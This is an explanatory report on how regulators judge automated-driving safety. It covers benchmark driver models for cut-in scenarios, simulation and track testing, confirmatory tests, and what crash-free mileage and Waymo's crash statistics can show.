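With v = 30 m/s, w = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.75 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 7 m/s², the safe distance is about 77 metres. If b, the rear car's guaranteed braking, is only 4 m/s², the distance rises to about 119 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these values as adjustable to what each society expects, so someone still has to decide how cautious they should be.

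RSS also has rules about cutting in, right of way and areas with limited visibility. The visibility rule applies to the parked van, since a car driving carefully slows down before it can detect whether anyone is there.

### One cut-in, two answers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Both are 2 metres wide and centred in lanes 3.5 metres wide. When the slower car is 23 metres ahead, it starts moving into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. If the automated car hasn't braked after 1.05 seconds, the slower car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the marking, the gap is 12.5 metres and the time to collision is 1.25 seconds.

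Under the regulation, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, so the automated car must avoid the crash. In the CCDM, the driver notices the cut-in 0.375 seconds after the sideways movement begins and starts braking 1.15 seconds after that, which is too late to avoid the crash. The table compares the gap left when each driver starts braking with the gap that driver needs.

| Benchmark | Braking starts after | Gap left | Gap needed | Result |
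|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's cut-in rule | 1.40 s | 9.0 m | 8.3 m | Avoidable |
| CCDM | 1.53 s | 7.8 m | 9.5 m | Unavoidable |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | 15.5 m | 14.1 m at most | Avoidable |
| RSS, if it reacts to the first sideways movement | 0.75 s | 15.5 m | 8.3 m | Avoidable |

The CCDM brakes harder than any of the others but still hits the other car, at less than 20 km/h. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds a slight deceleration of 0.4 m/s² as the driver's foot leaves the accelerator, but this wouldn't prevent the crash. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoids the crash with comfortable braking alone because it starts braking much earlier.

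Under RSS, the car must brake once both its forward and sideways distances are shorter than the safe distances. The 23-metre gap is far below the safe 77 metres from the start, so when the car brakes depends on the sideways distance. If it reacted more than about 0.7 seconds after the movement began, it would crash too. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that RSS assigns responsibility to whoever broke the rules for a proper response, so the driver who cut in would be responsible if the automated car had responded properly. An ADS could therefore be blameless in a crash that a more alert driver would have avoided.

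A manufacturer using the CCDM could classify this crash as unpreventable and exclude it from the system's failures, but one using the Fuzzy Safety Model couldn't. Regulation No. 157 limits the effect of this choice, because its direct rule still applies and automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that humans can't. Regulation No. 185 has no such rule covering every kind of road.

### Which model resembles a careful driver?

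In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared its own Fuzzy Safety Model with RSS and the two models then in Regulation No. 157. It criticised the other three models for assuming that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. Defensive drivers often slow gently before an emergency develops, and the study found that this anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios. The JRC also checked the models against real traffic data and found its own the most suitable. The UN amendment then included it.

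That is good evidence for rewarding anticipation, but the JRC was evaluating its own model. The traffic data came from drone recordings of ordinary motorway driving, which contain few emergencies.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the CCDM and the Fuzzy Safety Model on 38 real near-crashes from a large American driving study. In each one, another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

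The CCDM generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the 38 events. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the humans, and the researchers suspected that it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. They concluded that regulators should substantially improve the models before relying on them.

The formulas confirm the suspicion that the Fuzzy Safety Model is overcautious. At the speeds in the worked example, a car 90 metres ahead that drifts sideways at only 0.2 m/s would make it brake at about 2 m/s², though a collision would be nine seconds away. A car that drove like this might annoy people or cause sudden slowdowns behind it. But an overcautious model is a less dangerous benchmark than one that reacts slowly, because it makes more crashes count as preventable.

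The study can't show which model is better overall. Every human driver in the sample avoided the crash, so the models could match them at avoiding crashes but not beat them. The sample also left out cases where the driver steered away or was distracted. Still, a model of a "competent and careful" driver is too weak a benchmark if it crashes where ordinary volunteers didn't.

### Can a lower total justify new risks?

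Even with a perfect model driver, regulators would still have to decide whose safety should count. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 60 in vehicles and 40 on foot or on bicycles. After robotaxis replace human drivers, 30 people die in vehicles and 50 on foot or on bicycles. Total deaths have fallen by 20, but the streets have become more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists.

The case for accepting this is that refusing the robotaxis would let 20 more people die each year. Nobody knows in advance who those people will be, and most pedestrians also ride in cars, so many people would be safer overall. Banning every technology that can fail in a new way would also have kept out airbags. Early airbags killed some children and small adults who would otherwise have survived, but they saved far more people, and regulators kept them while requiring safer designs.

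The argument against this is that the people who take on the extra risk may get little in return. Someone who can't afford robotaxis still has to cross the road in front of them. Pedestrians can learn to watch for speeding drivers, but they can't easily guard against a neural network that fails to recognise someone in a certain coat. A new kind of failure can also recur across a whole fleet.

The law doesn't clearly settle whether safety gains for some people can offset losses for others. Regulation No. 157 defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk", which allows such offsetting. But it also forbids each preventable collision, so a manufacturer can't excuse one by pointing to crashes avoided elsewhere. Under the European Commission's rules, protecting people inside the vehicle must not take priority over protecting people outside it.

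The same EU rules require less of a vehicle with standing passengers when another car cuts in, because braking hard would throw the passengers about. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, an ordinary automated vehicle must avoid the crash if the time to collision is above 0.71 seconds, but with standing passengers the threshold is 1.32 seconds. The rules make no such allowance when the vehicle might hit a pedestrian or cyclist, which seems right, since they have no car to protect them.

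The best target is probably fewer deaths in total, together with limits for each group that could face more risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. In the city above, the robotaxis would fail until their developers had brought deaths outside the vehicle back to 40 or fewer. These limits would delay some benefits, and the delay would lead to deaths, but developers would have a strong reason to fix the problem instead of offsetting it with fewer deaths in other groups.

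In practice, such a target can protect only a limited number of groups. Suppose an ADS were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a regulator ran a separate test on each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. A regulator would do better to choose a few groups in advance, and to investigate individual crashes for signs of new failures that don't show up in the totals.

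## Testing in simulation, on the track and on the road

The shuttle between the railway station and the hospital might run for months before another car cuts in dangerously close. Its developers can't wait for that, so they describe such events as scenarios, traffic situations with parameters such as speeds and gaps. They create these scenarios in simulation, on a track or, where it's safe, on the road.

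### From real traffic to test scenarios

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, sets out principles for building scenarios. For the shuttle, the work might go like this:

1. The team collects situations. Crash reports and recordings of ordinary driving supply some of them. Experts supply others by going along the route and asking what could enter the shuttle's path at each point.
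2. It writes down how the automated driving system (ADS) should respond. If a car cuts in, for example, the shuttle should slow down and then follow it.
3. It turns each situation into parameters. "A car cuts in" becomes a gap, a speed and the time the lane change takes.
4. It picks values for each parameter, from ordinary to dangerous. The manufacturer needs evidence for its ranges, such as accident data, but the ranges for critical scenarios shouldn't stop at values someone has already recorded.
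5. It runs the tests and scores the results.

Crash reports are a good source of dangerous situations to test, but they mostly describe how humans crash. People crash when they are drunk or looking at a phone, while a neural network might fail because of low sun on a wet road. The experts therefore have to think about the weaknesses of the sensors and software as well as the traffic.

### Why nobody can test every combination

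Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h when a car cuts in. The team tries ten gaps, from 2 to 20 metres, ten speeds for the other car and ten durations for the lane change, which makes 1,000 combinations. Adding ten values each for rain, light and the size of the other car raises the total to a million.

At 30 seconds per run, one simulator working in real time would need about eight hours for the thousand combinations and nearly a year for the million. With ten parameters, it would need about 9,500 years. Companies can run many simulations at once, but each new parameter still multiplies the work by ten.

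Adaptive sampling reduces the number of runs by using earlier results to choose the next test. Suppose the other car is travelling at 20 km/h, and the shuttle starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after the car is 30 cm into its lane. The shuttle then needs a gap of just over 5 metres to avoid a crash. A tester who tries 10 metres (no crash), 4 metres (crash) and 6 metres (no crash) finds the boundary in three runs instead of ten. This method never needs more than four runs for ten gaps, so the whole set takes at most 400 runs instead of 1,000. The reduction is greater with finer steps. With 1,000 possible gaps, the method needs ten runs for each pair of the other two values.

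The team also needs a rule for which crashes count as failures. At a gap of 4 metres, the time to collision is 0.72 seconds, just over the EU's 0.71-second threshold for a vehicle with belted passengers, so this crash counts as a failure. A crash at 2 metres wouldn't.

*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) used a similar three-parameter cut-in to evaluate a faster testing method. The researchers first ran a full grid of 30 × 30 × 30 values, or 27,000 simulations, to locate the hazardous cases. They scored each run on a scale where 1 meant a collision and values close to 1 meant danger. Graded scores help adaptive sampling because near misses can guide the search for crashes.

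The shortcut in the shuttle example works only if a smaller gap is always more dangerous. This assumption is reasonable for braking but not for learned perception. A network might detect the car at 12 and 16 metres but miss it at 14 because of a reflection, and a search that had already found 10 metres safe would never test 14. Adaptive sampling is therefore better at finding the limits of the brakes and the planner than at finding isolated perception failures.

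### Coverage

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares tests built from scenarios with tests that simply add up miles. Scenarios are better for finding weaknesses in rare situations, and ordinary driving is better for finding them in common ones. Suppose a company divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of situation, and its ADS is weak in only one type. That type gets 100 tests. If it makes up one in 10,000 of the situations in normal traffic, the same amount of ordinary driving would include it about once. But if it makes up 5% of them, ordinary driving would include it about 500 times.

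UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) requires manufacturers to show that their tests cover the operational design domain (ODD) reasonably well. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions, under which the manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of coverage, and assessors check whether its virtual, track and road tests together are enough to support the safety case. Because road tests are part of that evidence, Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in saying that miles driven are not evidence under R185.

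A coverage figure applies only to the listed parameters. If pedestrians' clothing isn't listed, the shuttle's developers could test every listed combination of gap, speed and rain without learning what effect a pedestrian's coat has. It's hard to know in advance which details matter to a learned perception system.

### What each kind of test can show

| Setting | What it can show | What it misses | Who runs it |
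|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software reacts to thousands of variations, including crashes | Anything the simulator gets wrong, especially sensor readings | Mostly the manufacturer |
| Track | How the real sensors, software and brakes work together in a repeatable situation | Most of the variety of real streets and people | The manufacturer, then the authority or its technical service |
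| Public road | How the vehicle copes with real traffic, weather and roadworks | Rare dangers, which testers can't safely stage | The manufacturer, then the authority or its technical service |

A technical service is a testing organisation that works for the approval authority. Under the EU regulation, the authority or its technical service must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they fit the ODD, and simulation can't replace these tests.

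On the track, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h. It must also avoid a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the car in front swerves around it. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Without this test, a system could do well by braking for everything. The road tests cover junctions, roundabouts, temporary roadworks and, where relevant, police officers directing traffic.

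Some tests combine simulation with real equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's actual computer receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives on a track or test bed while a computer adds virtual traffic. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) points out that this lets a laboratory test situations involving more vehicles than it owns. The test vehicle's brakes and tyres are real, but it still detects virtual cars through simulated sensor signals.

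### When a simulation is credible

If a simulated shuttle brakes better than the real one, passing a test in simulation is weak evidence that the real shuttle would pass. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) therefore includes a framework for judging simulations.

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must keep a record of each version of the simulator, show that the people using it are competent, and document the data behind it. The manufacturer must also check the code for errors and find out which inputs affect the results most. It then compares simulated results with those from physical tests, using measures such as the detection rate, the vehicle's position over time and when braking starts. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own.

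Suppose the shuttle's team runs the pedestrian test 20 times on a track and 20 times in simulation. The real shuttle stops 1.2 metres short of the dummy on average, while the simulated one stops 2 metres short. The simulation overstates the average gap by 0.8 metres, so a simulated stop 0.5 metres short of the dummy could be a collision in reality. The team could correct the model, or count a simulated stop as a pass only if it leaves a large enough margin. The EU regulation requires safety margins that depend on how uncertain the results are, but it doesn't give a figure.

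Simulation results are hardest to check against real tests in the situations where simulation is most useful. Companies simulate a child running out in front of a bus at night because they can't stage it with a real child, so they have no real result for comparison. They have to assume that a simulator that matches the track tests is also accurate in situations nobody has staged. This assumption seems fairly safe for braking distances, because the physics is well understood, but much less safe for sensor data.

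*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU framework as "general and qualitative", and argues that it and four others are designed to assess single models rather than combinations of them. Small errors in separate models can add up. A camera model that detects a pedestrian slightly too early and a brake model that is slightly too strong might each be acceptable alone, but together they could let a vehicle pass a simulated test when it would crash in reality. The criticism isn't entirely fair to the EU regulation, which lists testing the integrated system as one way to validate a simulation. But manufacturers can choose other methods from the list, so authorities should insist on that one.

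### The gap between simulated and real sensor data

Sensor data are the weak point of simulation because many details affect what a sensor picks up. A camera image depends on glare, dirt on the lens and the texture of every surface. Dark clothing reflects less of a lidar's laser light, and spray can produce false returns. Radar signals bounce off crash barriers and parked cars before they come back. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that many simulators use simplified camera models so that they can run in real time, and that even better ones don't capture the full variety of the real world. A neural network can respond to differences between simulated and real streets that people don't notice.

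*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulator error. False confidence arises when a simulator misses failures that would happen in reality, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road. False alarms are failures that happen only in the simulator, and they waste engineers' time.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real camera and lidar data with data from pure simulation and from mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two images are identical, the purely simulated camera images scored 0.21 against the real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Mixed reality also cut the lidar error by more than 60%. The researchers found that the poor simulated input contributed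 to failures in driving behaviour.

Those tests used obstacles about 40 to 120 cm away, so the figures may not apply to a full-size car on a street. A similarity score also doesn't measure safety directly. A network might detect a pedestrian in a crude image but miss the same pedestrian in a nearly perfect one if the remaining difference affected the outline of a dark coat.

*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) checks simulated lidar by looking at how the density of its points changes with distance. A lidar with a beam every 0.2 degrees in both directions would put about 170 points on an adult at 20 metres but only about 40 at 40 metres. A simulator that put 80 points on the adult at 40 metres would make detection too easy. This check takes little effort, but it wouldn't reveal errors in how the simulator treats rain or dark clothing.

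Developers can also test without simulated sensor data. They can give the planning software a perfect list of objects, which tests its decisions but not perception. They can also replay real recordings, which tests perception but can't show how the shuttle's actions would change the scene, because the recording stays the same even if the shuttle brakes. Neither method tests the whole chain from sensor to brake.

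Research hasn't closed this gap. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the differences between simulation and reality, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as both sensor similarity and driving behaviour. They warn that making a simulation more realistic doesn't by itself prove that simulated and physical tests would give the same verdict. For certification, this agreement matters more than realistic images.

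### What the UN forum has left open

The UN vehicle forum is working on common rules for virtual testing across all its regulations, not only those for automated driving. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a workshop held on 7 May 2026, on which France reported. Most participants wanted to base the rules on the new ADS regulation. They agreed that amending an existing resolution would be the best way to cover both the 1958 and 1998 treaties. Virtual testing would remain an alternative to physical testing.

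By autumn, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum had two approaches to consider, a proposal from the UK and the European Commission based on R185 and a "multi-layer approach" from the carmakers' association OICA. Participants still had to settle the definitions, the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty and safety margins, and the qualifications that authorities and technical services need, all of which had been on the list in some form in May. They suggested another workshop in January and a small working group.

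The safety margins and credibility levels are the most important of these because they determine how much a simulated pass is worth. Until the forum agrees on them, one authority could accept the shuttle's simulated stop with 0.5 metres to spare while another rejects it. Assessors' qualifications also matter, since an assessor who can't judge a lidar model has to rely on the manufacturer's account of it.

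### The authority's own tests

An authority can check some of the manufacturer's evidence by running its own tests, which R185 calls confirmatory testing. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a paper explaining the provision, proposes that assessors choose scenarios to suit the ADS, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. They may use virtual tests if the simulator is suitable for those tests.

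Two SAE proposals from April 2026 address how far assessors can go beyond the manufacturer's own tests. *ADS* (2026) would let them point out missing scenarios, request more evidence and vary the tests. The requests would have to follow "agreed upon protocols", which could give the manufacturer some influence over its own examination. The other proposal describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's results, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly.

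Varying the tests matters because a company can optimise for a fixed public test. Volkswagen did this deliberately by programming diesel cars to detect the laboratory emissions test and cut their emissions only during it. Developers could do the same unintentionally if they train a perception network on thousands of images of the standard pedestrian dummy. The network may become very good at detecting that dummy but no better at detecting people.

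Secret tests would prevent this, but they would be unfair to manufacturers, who need to know what they have to achieve. The EU regulation has a sensible compromise. It publishes the scenario types and performance requirements, while the authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout and must record them so that others can repeat the test.

The rules for automated valet parking, which the EU added in March 2026, give the manufacturer more influence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If the manufacturer chose something the size of a seven-year-old, the standard test wouldn't show whether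 the car stops for a toddler. The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios, so it should ask for a smaller dummy.

Even well-chosen confirmatory tests have limits, because an authority can run only a few. Suppose the shuttle passes every published test but fails 10% of the possible variations. An assessor who tries 20 variations at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the shuttle fails only 1% of them, the chance falls to 18%. An assessor using surprise variations is therefore likely to catch a system tuned to the published tests, but will usually miss a rarer weakness.

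## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Miles driven without a crash can rule out a very unreliable system but not a slightly unreliable one. A short formula called the rule of three gives the lowest crash rate that a given number of crash-free miles can rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance r of crashing in every mile, and one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through a single mile without a crash is 1 − r, so its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is very close to e^(−rn). The highest crash rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

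e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. A vehicle with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far without crashing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so ruling out a higher rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at around 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which would make the distance roughly 215 to 275 million miles.

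A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Showing that a system is better than human drivers can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a system's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving an improvement. A much safer system would need fewer miles, because its record would differ more from the human one.

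California's mileage thresholds look small beside these numbers. The table shows what a company could conclude if it completed them without a crash.

| Miles without a crash | Where the figure comes from | Rules out crash rates above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One testing stage for a low-speed vehicle | One in 3,300 miles |
| 50,000 | One testing stage for a light vehicle | One in 16,700 miles |
| 100,000 | Both testing stages for a light vehicle | One in 33,300 miles |
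| 1,000,000 | Both testing stages for a heavy truck | One in 333,000 miles |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in four US urban areas had a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles, not counting freeways. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. A robotaxi that crashed five times as often as those drivers would still have a 36% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. Ruling out a crash rate worse than the human one would take about 740,000 crash-free miles.

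Even these bounds hold only if the test miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive later. For the shuttle between the railway station and the hospital, 50,000 miles is about 27,000 trips along the same 3 km. If it made them all in a dry summer, they would be little evidence of how safely it drives in a wet November.

### Why milder crashes give an answer sooner

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so measuring a fleet's injury rate takes much less driving than measuring its death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to rule out an injury rate higher than that of human drivers.

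Using injuries or ordinary crashes to predict deaths also requires assuming that the system's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. In the IIHS data, about one in 184 human crash involvements was fatal. If an ADS crashed 80% less often and the same share of its crashes were fatal, it would have 80% fewer fatal crashes. But if it occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian and never braked, a larger share of its crashes could be fatal. If that share were one in 37, the ADS would have about as many fatal crashes as human drivers.

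Driverless vehicles and human drivers have different mixes of crash types. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on driverless vehicles with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Depending on the definitions, the share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless vehicles was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. So a regulator can't apply the human ratio of deaths to crashes without evidence that the system's remaining crashes aren't unusually severe.

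### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo. It runs to the end of June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Human benchmark for the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
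| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's rounded percentages and differences. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard formula for rare events, to Waymo's counts. They don't include any error in Waymo's human benchmark.

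Serious crashes fell by more than injury crashes overall, whereas a system that crashed rarely but badly would show the opposite. But the 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes, and two more would lower it to 91%. The count could miss some serious crashes, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it as unknown if it can't get one in time.

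Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. The company also posts its crash and mileage data so others can repeat the calculation. In September 2026, Waymo called the results "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injury. The reduction in injuries seems clear, but the figure of 841 depends heavily on the human benchmark.

### Building a fair human benchmark

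The reported crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers aren't directly comparable, because federal reporting rules covered even very minor contact during the years IIHS studied, while people often don't tell the police about a crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, compared with 4.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. Without accounting for the difference in reporting, Waymo's cars look nearly twice as likely to crash.

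Waymo deals with this by focusing on injuries and airbag deployments, and by raising the human injury figure. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 real ones. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%, and the number of avoided crashes from 841 to about 513.

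The correction for under-reporting is reasonable, but it's a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may vary between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so they probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The choice of roads can matter even more. Waymo uses human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS got only 1.27, because it used the wider urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for under-reporting. IIHS also left out Waymo crashes too minor to report. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 90% below the human benchmark by Waymo's method and 76% below it by IIHS's, over different periods.

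Crash rates can also mislead when they count different things. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

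Robotaxis also drive many miles with no one inside who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Jang found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes caused injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but they probably explain some of the fall in injuries.

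### A check from outside the company

IIHS used a different method from Waymo's. Three researchers read reports on 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including the 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

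Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

Results for smaller categories were much less certain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but the interval ran from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. Waymo later counted nine injury crashes where 65 were expected, which suggests the earlier result was due to chance.

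The check isn't fully independent, because IIHS had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of the researchers had previously written research guidelines with Waymo staff. But the researchers judged the crashes themselves and still found a large reduction.

Another comparison used insurance claims, which avoid the problem of police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re led this research in collaboration with Waymo.

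All these benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN target is a competent and careful driver. If careful drivers crash two-thirds as often as the average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes becomes 73% when measured against them. Nobody knows the true ratio, but Waymo would still have fewer injury crashes even if careful drivers were considerably safer than that.

### Other operators

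Waymo is the only operator whose published mileage supports this kind of comparison. Teoh and colleagues report that other companies release little or none, and that no national rule requires them to. The researchers counted 64 reportable driverless crashes by Waymo and 41 by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. They couldn't tell which fleet had the higher crash rate because they didn't have Cruise's mileage.

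Jang compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data but can't show how often any company's vehicles crash. A fleet that crashed ten times as often as Waymo's would look the same if it had the same mix of crashes. Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison.

Another problem is that operators write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. To compare companies, a regulator would need each company's mileage, and crash records that don't depend on its wording.

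Until other companies publish similar data, Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo. A new company shouldn't get credit for it just because its cars also have no driver.

### Software changes, selected roads and remote help

Waymo's software changed many times during the 271.3 million miles, so the total doesn't describe any single version. Waymo replies that recent miles make up more of the total because its fleet has grown so quickly. At least a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. The results have also been fairly stable. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The reductions are now 93% and 86%.

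But a good average across software versions can hide a bad update. To show that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need to drive it about 14 million miles without a serious crash. At its pace in early 2026, that would take its whole fleet about four weeks, and a dangerous version could hurt people in that time. The long record is better evidence for Waymo's process for developing and releasing software than for the latest release.

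Another problem is that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by using human crashes from the same areas, but it can't adjust for everything. For example, it doesn't account for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

IIHS also couldn't adjust its comparison for speed limits, because nobody had mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes.

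The record is evidence that Waymo is safe on the streets where it drives, but not that it is safe in snow, which the five areas rarely get, or on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. Even among those areas, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

Remote help seems less of a problem. A Waymo car can ask a human agent for information in an unusual situation, so the record covers both the car and its support staff. That's fair if the service keeps the same support, and a remote agent could hardly help when another car cuts in and leaves only a second to react. But a company that wanted to run the same cars with far fewer agents would need new evidence.

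### Too few miles for deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of having none over the same distance.

At the IIHS human rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crash involvements over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo doesn't publish its own number separately, saying it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so the number is probably between zero and three. Waymo's rate would be significantly below the human rate with zero or one, but not with two or three. The comparison is rough because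 the cities and years differ, but Waymo should publish the number.

One crash could therefore change the conclusion, even if it revealed little about the driving system. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published count doesn't cover Dallas or that date, but the method includes such crashes regardless of fault.

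Waymo also points to simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that humans had already caused, so they can't show how often the system would cause a fatal crash that a human would have avoided.

### Why a first approval needs other evidence

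In 2020, the year Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Even with no crashes, that distance would be enough to rule out only crash rates above about one per 25,000 miles. The much stronger evidence available now exists only because the cars were already driving on public roads.

A company can log miles before launch by testing with a safety driver, but the driver prevents some of the crashes the company is trying to count. The company then has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the quality of its simulation.

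Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Suppose a regulator lets a new robotaxi company drive one million miles without safety drivers. If its cars crash ten times as often as human drivers, they will have about 41 reportable crashes instead of four, and the regulator can stop the pilot long before it ends. Even if their fatal crash rate is also ten times the human rate, the expected number of fatal crashes over the full million miles is only about 0.2.

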